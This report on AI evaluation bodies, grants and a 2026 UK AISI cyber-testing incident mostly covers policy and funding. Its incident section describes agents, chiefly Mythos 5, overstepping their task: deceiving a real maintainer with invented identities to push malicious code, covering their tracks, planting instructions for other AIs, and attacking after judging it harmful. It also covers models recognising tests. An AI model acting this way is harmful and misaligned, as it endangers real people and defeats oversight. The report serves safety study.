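| What should evaluators with limited resources do first? | France: work out which decision the test will inform, and start with light tests |
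| How much should evaluators disclose? | Canada: as much as possible, but not details such as weapons-related test data or jailbreak methods |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None announced |
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems and not just models? | Singapore: build realistic conditions, and measure how the system reached a result as well as the result |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, around the time of the Seoul meeting. It is mainly for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a program or an AI model can mark. It draws heavily on draft guidance from NIST, so the United States has considerably influenced the Network's methods even though it did not join the later exercises.

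The document is much more specific than the eight practices. It says evaluators should always score answers the same way when they compare models, though prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. They should check AI graders against human judgement on a sample of answers, keep full logs, and record which company hosted the model and whether its safeguards were on. They should also look for models that cheat or seem to realise they are being tested.

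If the three teams had followed this advice in 2024, they would have extracted the answers in the same way and might have avoided the false gap in mathematics. The nine-point gap between the British and American reading scores could have remained, because the guidance allows different prompts for different purposes, so both scores could have been valid. Readers could at least have learned the reason for the gap from the two reports.

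The guidance also warns against adjusting a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score, because the prompt may then work only on those questions. It suggests using 70 to 80% of a benchmark for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final test. This is sound advice, but it leaves small benchmarks with too few questions for a precise score. Cybench has 40 challenges, so keeping a quarter leaves ten. For a model that can solve half of such challenges, the standard error of its score would be about 16 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish most rival models. The hardest benchmarks tend to be small because experts have to write every task, and the guidance doesn't offer a good solution to this problem.

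### From safety to measurement

The Network dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, after UK AISI and CAISI had done the same earlier that year (Hersey and Yoo, 2025). In the mission statement from its founding meeting, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had described its members as technical organisations "that aim to advance AI safety". In December 2025, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the members' evolving priorities and the pace of AI development, and stressed that public trust is vital to the adoption of AI.

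One objection is that tests designed without a view of what is dangerous may measure whatever is easy to score. The guidance document gives this objection some support because it leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents and of how a model is inclined to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person to do harm, which are the methods that bear most directly on catastrophic risks. It also leaves out how to interpret results. The members have not agreed on whether a test needs a theory of harm. This is one of the two open questions on which no institute has announced a paper.

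The change was smaller in practice than the new name suggests. In 2024, when the network still had "safety" in its name, the pilot report already put testing methods ahead of "novel or safety-oriented results". CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presents the refocus as a response to the growing need for robust, scientific assessment. The pilot's results support this. If three well-equipped institutes can differ by six points on school mathematics because of how they extract the answers, they are unlikely to agree on how far a model would help someone build a weapon.

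Politics probably mattered too. In February 2026 NIST said that the United States participates to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests". An administration with these aims can more easily support a group that works on measurement than one that works on safety. A less distinctive name may well be worth accepting to keep the country with most of the leading developers involved. But the statement shows that the technical focus has not made the Network politically neutral.

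A group of ten governments is also poorly suited to work on the most dangerous capabilities, because the details are too sensitive to share so widely. Members can still do that work alone or in pairs, as UK AISI and CAISI do. The narrower focus disadvantages the smaller institutes more, because they cannot easily develop their own tests for biological or cyber risks and the Network's guidance so far includes little on how to do it. The guidance leaves open the possibility of covering these areas later, and in Seoul the members said they would give particular attention to agents next. Guidance on testing agents for fraud, leaks and hacking would return to the subjects of the Network's 2025 exercise.

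## Universities as research partners and grant holders

Academics take part in this work in three main ways. Some hold grants for their own research, some write joint studies with government scientists, and some belong to a US consortium that NIST set up to work on how to measure AI. UK AISI has run the main grant schemes and joint studies.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched its largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. The scheme funds research on alignment, which the institute's *Our priority research areas* splits into the problems of stopping AI systems that attempt something dangerous and designing systems that do not attempt it.

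The fund opened with over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute announced the first awards in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

| Kind of funder | Members |
|---|---|
| Governments and public research bodies | UK AISI, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) |
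| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services |
| Foundations, investors and other private bodies | The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy |

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The February announcements give no figure for any other backer. Some of the support is computing time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Amazon and Anthropic would supply it, and DIGIT reported that up to £5 million in cloud credits was on offer.

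The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It scored each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped the shortlisted teams refine their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. Sixty won funding, or about one in thirteen applicants. The winners came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

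The £12 million from later backers probably made a large difference. Before they joined, Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote that about 100 proposals were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average is about £450,000, based on £27 million for 60 projects.

### What the grants pay for

The institute has described three of the projects in some detail. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems. One of their topics is memory. A developer can build an AI system that forgets events such as last week's inspection, which a company cannot make an employee do. This may offer ways to shape the system's behaviour that have no human equivalent.

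At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, so researchers could in principle work out how likely each kind of solution is and steer training towards the safer ones. The researchers have to find out whether the method works at a meaningful scale, and whether predicting the outcome of training makes it easier to control.

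The third grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses, another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, also has a grant for five full-time researchers to study for two years whether models can tell when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would get good results in UK AISI and CAISI evaluations, however carefully the two bodies designed them.

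Ten months is too short to judge this kind of research. The institute's pages on the fund describe the projects' aims but give no findings yet.

In February, the government said a second round of the fund would open in the summer. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely" without giving a reason, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A gap between rounds harms universities more than companies, because a professor who cannot promise a doctoral student several years of funding may not be able to take the student on.

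### The smaller schemes

UK AISI ran two earlier, much smaller grant programmes. The Systemic Safety Grants paid for work on protecting institutions that adopt AI, such as hospitals, banks and energy networks. The Challenge Fund covers safeguards, cyber-attacks and other questions more closely related to the institute's testing. The table draws on the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, *Grants* and pages on the Alignment Project.

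| Scheme | Opened | Size of grant | Applications | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | October 2024 | Up to £200,000 | Over 300 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million | Over 800 | 60 |

The institute stays involved in the research it funds through these schemes. Shortlisted applicants to the Challenge Fund work with one of its "research sponsors" on their final proposal, and grant holders attend regular progress meetings. The sponsor can steer an academic towards questions that testers need answered. But the institute then chooses between proposals it has helped to write, which may favour applicants who already share its views.

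The Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers have reported on agreed milestones. A large university can cover a month's salaries while it waits, but a small non-profit may struggle to do so. Milestones also suit predictable projects better than those that might fail but still produce useful findings.

### An experiment on political persuasion

UK AISI's study of political persuasion is a good example of joint research, because neither AISI nor its university partners could easily have done it alone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 AI models and 707 political issues. *Science* published it in December 2025. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) puts the number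 of conversations at about 91,000.

Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with a model instructed to change their minds, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average rating afterwards and that of a control group, in percentage points. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and how much information it had about the person, to see which of these mattered. The table gives the main results from Hackenburg and colleagues.

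| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| A conversation in place of a written message of 200 words | 41% to 52% more persuasive |
| Extra training aimed at persuasion | Up to 51% more persuasive |
| Instructions to rely on facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 27% more persuasive (10.6 points against 8.3) |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | About 1.6 points |
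| Arguments tailored to the individual | About 0.4 points on average |

In the experiments, tailoring arguments to individuals made AI only a little more persuasive, and a modest amount of further training could increase persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computing power. These results differ from what many people had feared, which was that AI would persuade by exploiting personal data, or that only the largest models would be dangerous. A political campaign could therefore make a small open-weight model much more persuasive, and a government that watched only the biggest developers would miss this.

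One of the training methods does not require the model's weights, so anyone who can buy access to a closed model could use it. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade people. At each turn the chatbot drafted several replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive.

More worryingly, the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. When they combined the settings to get the most persuasion, the effect rose to 15.9 points, and the models made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims and 16%, so the most persuasive setup produced roughly seven false claims per conversation instead of one. This doesn't show that false claims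 persuade better than true ones, since a model pushed to produce many facts may simply run out of accurate ones.

About 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later among the participants the researchers recontacted. But participants had agreed to take part in a study and had a reason to keep talking. Outside an experiment, many people would close the window when a chatbot started to argue about tax policy. The sample was not representative of the British population, and a shift on an opinion scale does not necessarily mean a changed vote. The models are also at least a year and a half old, so the absolute figures may be too low for current models, though the comparison between methods is likely to remain valid for longer.

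### Who contributed what

Five of the study's ten authors belonged to UK AISI, and two of those five, Kobi Hackenburg and Christopher Summerfield, also held posts at Oxford. The other five came from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. The paper lists departments of psychology, sociology, management and information science. Hackenburg and Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics are joint first authors.

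The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* describes the work as the institute's own study, "carried out with colleagues" at the universities. The institute presumably provided much of the money and engineering, since experiments on this scale need both. The academic partners brought experience in measuring attitudes and, through publication in *Science*, review by people with no stake in the institute. Few of the institute's tests of unreleased models get this kind of review.

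The subject made this partnership easier because the researchers could use publicly available models and the results contained no official secrets. A joint study of how well an unreleased model designs pathogens would be much harder to arrange and even harder to publish.

### The NIST consortium

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 and launched it in early 2024 with more than 200 members, which later grew to more than 280. It brought together universities, companies, civil society groups, and state and local governments. According to MeriTalk, members include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, as OpenMined did with CAISI, and contributes expertise, data, products or models.

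The consortium was supposed to help write guidelines and standards for measuring AI, but it has few documented results. When NIST relaunched it on 29 May 2026, the agency credited it with "laying a foundation for global AI metrology" (the science of measurement) but named no document it had finished. Members' comments may well have improved NIST's drafts, but an outsider cannot easily tell which changes came from them.

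Funding was a problem from the start. Rumman Chowdhury, a former head of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, called the institute behind the consortium an "unfunded mandate", VentureBeat reported. In December 2023, members of both parties on the House science committee had complained that NIST had planned research grants for the institute without announcing a competition. UK AISI issued open calls for proposals, which avoided that complaint.

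The relaunch dropped "safety" from the name, and the group is now the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop placed the change in the wider shift of policy under President Trump. The consortium will concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, it has six task groups:

- One drafts early versions of standards for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements.
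- One develops tools for annotating risks, for use in a NIST programme on AI's effects.
- One looks for gaps in the science of evaluation.
- One works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, on misinformation, leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks in language models.
- One writes templates for documenting data, models and tests.
- One shares methods for evaluating chemical and biological risks.

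NIST is restarting the chemical and biological group, the clearest sign that the relaunch has kept some of the original concern with severe harm. NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that they had largely stopped. New members can apply at any time.

The membership terms may put off academics. A member may describe the consortium in public only in a paragraph that NIST has written, and NIST tells members that "any further public statements should not be made." Members who plan an outside article, such as an opinion piece, must send the draft to NIST for clearance. NIST has an understandable interest in stopping companies from using membership as advertising, and the approved paragraph includes a statement that NIST does not endorse products. But a professor who joins to advise on testing may also want to criticise the government's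 testing in a newspaper. NIST does not explain whether the clearance rule covers ordinary research papers.

### American agreements with universities

NIST's largest known award to a university in this field was $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University in 2024, before the consortium's relaunch. The award funded a centre on measuring AI and managing its risks. NIST wanted the centre to put evaluation methods into practice and train new scientists. Carnegie Mellon described the centre as supporting the NIST AI Innovation Lab, which is separate from CAISI.

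In October 2026 the White House announced a computing consortium of universities in the American southeast. The University of Kentucky's *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium* reports 15 members, and Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt among founding members of Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium* (2026) names Vanderbilt as one of the founders. Shared computers could help academics run large open-weight models, but not closed ones. Neither university presents the consortium as a partnership with CAISI.

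CAISI has done less with universities than UK AISI has, at least in public. This fits its much smaller budget and its role as industry's contact point in government, which gives it more reason to sign agreements with developers than with universities.

### Getting access to models

The UK AI Security Institute advertises "priority access to top models" in its recruitment text. University researchers usually have only the same access to closed models as paying customers. If their results change from one month to the next, they may not be able to tell whether the developer has altered the model.

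The Alignment Project tries to help grant holders with cloud computing and credits for commercial models, which make bigger experiments affordable. This support does not by itself give them the unreleased models or versions with weakened safeguards that government testers have received. The research agreement between UK AISI and Google DeepMind gives government scientists access to the company's data but includes no commitments to universities.

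Many academics turn to open-weight models. These could be enough for the Stanford project on optimisers, because the researchers need to control the training themselves. They work less well for questions about one company's product, such as whether its monitoring system catches a dangerous user.

CAISI is exploring a technical remedy with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes joint research on evaluations that preserve privacy. According to ExecutiveGov, OpenMined's PySyft software lets a researcher analyse data without seeing or copying it. Typically, the data stays on its owner's computers. The researcher writes a program, the owner checks it and runs it on the real data, and the researcher receives only the result the owner approves.

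Applied to AI, this could let an academic study a developer's safety logs without reading customers' conversations, or let a government use secret test questions without giving them to the company. It would remove one good reason for refusing access, but a company that didn't want an outsider to find a flaw could still refuse. Whoever approves the programs and results also has considerable control over the research.

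### Publishing and secrecy

Academics' careers depend on publishing, but government testers often have to keep their findings private. For example, UK AISI did not publish its 2024 biology results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1. A young researcher who spent two years on such tests might have few papers to show a hiring committee.

The grant schemes reduce this conflict by paying mostly for work that can be published. Research on incentives or training methods, for example, can be described without listing dangerous laboratory steps. As a result, outside experts are least involved in the tests where a mistake would matter most. A university biologist could probably improve a secret evaluation of biological risk, but researchers without access to it could not check her work.

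The persuasion study shows that openness also carries risks. Hackenburg and colleagues explained how to make a chatbot more persuasive, and a campaign could use their advice. Publishing the study was still reasonable, because the techniques are variants of well-known ones and voters, regulators and platforms cannot prepare for a method they have not heard of. The case for publishing a new way to defeat a safeguard that millions of people rely on would be much weaker.

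### Movement of staff

UK AISI recruited academics from its first weeks. By September 2023 it had hired professors from Oxford and Cambridge, according to an early progress report that the institute lists. Some academics kept their university posts, as Summerfield and Hackenburg did. Joint posts let a university keep its researcher and give the government someone who still teaches and publishes. But the researcher then has two employers, and one may hold confidential information about a company that the other wants to study.

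Companies attract people with pay that neither universities nor government can match. Britain has responded by funding groups of researchers. In June 2026 it gave £60 million to AI laboratories at Oxford and University College London, more than twice the funding for the Alignment Project. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, presented this as an admission that the country cannot outspend the big technology companies.

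Irving's career shows that pay was not his only reason for choosing a job. He left DeepMind for the government, and argued in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination was important and short of resources. In 2026 he announced that he would leave to start a non-profit. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) called the institute his favourite job so far and gave family reasons for moving back to California. According to 80,000 Hours, he is now chief scientist of Resolution, which researches how to align superintelligent AI. Tom Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, had worked on the institute's pre-deployment tests.

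Such moves spread knowledge, and a former government tester can be a valuable colleague in a university or a charity. But only months after the first awards from its largest grant fund, UK AISI lost the scientist who had publicly championed the fund. Losing someone like that harms a small institute more than it would a large company.

### Companies that fund research on their own products

All four companies that pay into the Alignment Project sell AI models or access to them. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence the choice of projects, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, and UK AISI oversees the selection. The timing supports OpenAI's assurance for the first round, because Irving's team had already picked out its most promising proposals while still looking for the extra money. OpenAI's contribution therefore mainly increased the number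 of proposals that could be funded. A company could gain more influence over a later round if the institute feared losing a fifth of its fund.

A separate problem is that some of the fund's advisers have ties to AI developers or to a grant winner. The board includes Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted. The government's list of advisers gives only Kolter's university post and omits Bengio's connection with LawZero, which won a grant. The UK AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, so they may have had no say over individual awards. Publishing who stood aside from which decisions would take little effort.

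Public funders can have conflicts of interest too. Matt Clifford resigned in September 2026 as chair of ARIA, the British research agency that backs the Alignment Project, because of a role at Anthropic, which also backs the project. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that the chair of a parliamentary committee said "questions remain" about conflicts of interest. No public evidence connects his role with any of the Alignment Project's grants.

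Company money is less troubling in alignment research than it would be in safety testing. If a Stanford physicist finds a more predictable way to train models, OpenAI and everyone else benefit. Company and public interests diverge when a study might find that a product is unsafe to sell, or that a whole approach to building AI is a mistake. Pooling money from many sources and letting a public body choose what to fund is a sensible protection. It is probably stronger than the protection offered by a fund the industry runs itself, such as the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes that fund's grants of more than $5 million to 11 recipients.

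Computing credits also influence what academics study, though less visibly. Researchers tend to study the models they can use cheaply, so a company that gives away access to its own model makes that model the convenient choice. Credits that work with several developers' models, or on public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI, would leave academics freer to choose.

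## The 2026 UK testing incident and its investigations

In late July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing for hacking ability went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute was comparing two of its cyber ranges, or simulated networks, and each agent had to find a protected piece of data inside one. The institute ran seven models 122 times in all, according to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August.

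The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Both practices were routine in its cyber tests at the time.

### From the alert to the public report

On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the staff running the test began reviewing the agent's activity. They found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and cut internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated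 the machines.

The response was fast, but the warning came late, as the unsanctioned actions had begun on Saturday 25 July. General network monitoring caught them because nobody had built monitoring for the test itself. The most serious run ended when the model reached its token limit, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), so the shutdown may not have stopped it.

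Staff then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and manual reading. Before publishing anything, the institute told GitHub what the agents had done. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left on the site and to notify the users Mythos 5 had dealt with. The institute also contacted other affected parties. Its post of 4 August does not give the date it told Anthropic and OpenAI, but it was already investigating with both companies when the post was published. Anthropic responded publicly the same day, calling for a "broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

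OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed similar incidents in the previous two weeks. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new products. That explanation doesn't fit the British case well, because the institute sells no models and its report described its own mistakes. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the institute "a good group" that was trying to think the problems through.

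### How the counts fit together

The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 runs because it covers only Mythos 5. The tenth run used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
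| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The 19 actions were not 19 separate incidents. Most belonged to a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence that they are safer. They had about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in 10% of runs would still have about a 39% chance of completing nine without misbehaving.

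In some runs, the institute mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 received these faulty instructions in 10 runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of them. These are not the same 10 runs in which agents acted on the live internet.

### What the agents did

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then concluded that the target system obtained software from GitHub and chose a project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. It proposed a malicious change to the code and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

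As part of the same effort, it sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It also planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

The serious attempts failed. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. The institute found no resulting harm but acknowledged that some actions had limited effects outside the test. It also wrote that in several cases the attempts nearly succeeded and the outcome depended on people being vigilant.

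Anthropic also reviewed the other eight Mythos 5 runs. According to XenoSpectrum, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of them and tried to plant instructions to steer AI code reviewers in five. The password guessing appears to conflict with the institute's August statement that no agent had tried to break out of its sandbox (the sealed environment around the test) or attack the institute's systems. The two accounts are compatible if the computer was the agent's own machine inside the sandbox.

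### Shared responsibility

The institute accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had not told the agents to use the internet only for tools or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Faulty instructions in some runs may also have pushed agents towards forbidden routes, though the institute noted that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

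Earlier reports had given good reason to expect agents to look for routes their testers had not planned, though none predicted that an agent would invent people to deceive a stranger. In April, UK AISI described an agent that, from inside a sandbox, worked out the institute's name and the identity of a person operating it. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, the institute published its findings on cheating in hacking tests, and OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

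The test conditions do not fully explain the incident, because Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol behaved so differently under them. If the two models had been equally likely to misbehave and their runs had been independent, a split of nine runs to one or worse against Mythos 5 would have occurred only about 2% of the time. Some agents reused what others had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent and the true figure is somewhat higher. But most of the difference probably comes from the models themselves, for which their developers are responsible.

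According to eWeek, Anthropic accepted that both security controls and the model's behaviour had failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the British case with three of the company's own incidents, which it had reported on 30 July. In those, an outside company's test environment had connected Claude models to the internet by mistake, whereas UK AISI had done so on purpose.

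The institute stressed that its set-up did not reflect how the public uses frontier models, which is true of most users but less so of some Mythos 5 customers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers the model to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers that are in Fable 5, its general-release model. An invited customer who gave an agent a hard task and open internet access might therefore come fairly close to the test conditions.

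The Record reported that these disclosures had raised questions about who is liable when a test goes wrong. The institute's post does not discuss who would have had to compensate the maintainer or the software's users if the attack had succeeded. An understanding between a tester and a developer could not settle that, because the victims would not have been party to it. A court would presumably have looked at who controlled the test and what each side knew about the model.

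In practice, the tester has to be responsible for containment, because only the tester can close the connection. UK AISI (2026) took this position in October, writing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Developers can help by warning testers early about what their models have done elsewhere. Mythos 5 had also uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a different hacking challenge. Anthropic reported that incident on 9 September and rated it about as serious as the British one.

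### The two assessments of 23 October

Anthropic and UK AISI discussed their findings as they worked and published separate studies of Mythos 5's behaviour on the same day. They had agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. Anthropic studied the most serious run in depth and then the other eight. UK AISI focused on the most serious run and on whether other models would do the same.

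*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's main experiment, which returned models to the moment just before the attack. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's record of its work with a summary, so that the record does not become too long for the model to read at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue, with another AI model imitating the internet to prevent any real-world effects. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

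After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%. A real operator would also normally put such an order in the main instructions rather than in a summary. Still, because a model can answer a safety question correctly and then do the opposite, questioning it is a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

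Five of the six other models in this experiment showed the same gap between answers and behaviour to some extent. For the two OpenAI models and Mythos 5.1, the evidence depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", reaching conclusions that let it continue with the task. They listed 15 kinds of argument they judged clearly invalid. For example, the model found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes should sometimes have supported the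 opposite conclusion, so the one-sidedness is better evidence of bias than the number of errors. Mythos 5 also made more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, which suggests that lack of ability was not the cause.

This evidence comes largely from the models' own written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect how they reached a decision. The researchers acknowledged this, and added that they could not have understood the incident without the written reasoning. Anthropic's analysis of its own incidents had found a similar bias towards treating targets as simulated.

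To find out how common the behaviour was, the institute then built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them. Each model started with a summary of failed attempts, as in the real incident. The table gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
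|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zeros for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it identified no workable attack, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low because the model often ran out of room to continue.

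Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that Anthropic's later models did much better. OpenAI's later models did worse in the institute's test, rising from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Better training or better test recognition

The two assessments differ on why Anthropic's newer models behave better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed. UK AISI replied, in effect, that it could not tell, because the newer models are also much better at noticing when someone is testing their behaviour.

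In such a test, a model may attack more freely than it would in reality if it thinks its targets are fake, and less freely if it thinks the test is about its conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

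A rough calculation shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose that a newer model never attacks when it recognises the test, which happens in a share *r* of runs, and otherwise attacks at Mythos 5's rate, *a*. Its observed attack rate would then be

(1 − *r*) × *a*.

Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs for recognition alone to explain the fall in the rate from 60% to 0.3%. eWeek reported that in Anthropic's own simulations, severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% of runs with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1. Recognition in about 63% of runs would be enough to explain that smaller drop.

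The available figures on recognition come from other tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's finding that recognising a test shaped a substantive choice in 35% of Mythos 5.1's transcripts from a general behavioural audit, and in 43% of Mythos 5.2's. Recognition may well be more common in a hacking challenge, which is more obviously a test than many of the situations in that audit. But a rate of 99.5% would be extraordinary, and training probably accounts for at least part of the improvement, though it may have taught the models only to avoid one recognisable kind of attack.

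The post mainly criticises Anthropic for measuring how often its models recognise tests but saying little about how recognition changes their behaviour. The same information is missing from this dispute. UK AISI cannot settle the question from outside because it lacks details of how Anthropic trained the models. Anthropic could compare the same model's behaviour with its recognition of tests suppressed and intact, if its tools for reading the model's internal states are good enough.

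The institute was also investigating its own test, and Anthropic was investigating its own product. The institute said in August that it intended to have the evaluator METR review the incident independently, and in October it was giving METR the transcripts. That review is separate from the one Anthropic arranged in September, which gave METR eight weeks of wide access to study Anthropic's own incidents.

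### The pause and the new test environment

After the incident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests for about nine weeks. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), posted on 1 October, announced that it could now resume most evaluation work. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, had helped with the repairs. The institute had promised three changes before restarting the riskiest tests, and reported that it had made them all:

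- **Internet access.** Staff must now justify giving an agent access, where previously it was standard in cyber tests. Finer controls limit what an agent can reach.
- **Live monitoring.** New monitoring follows a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
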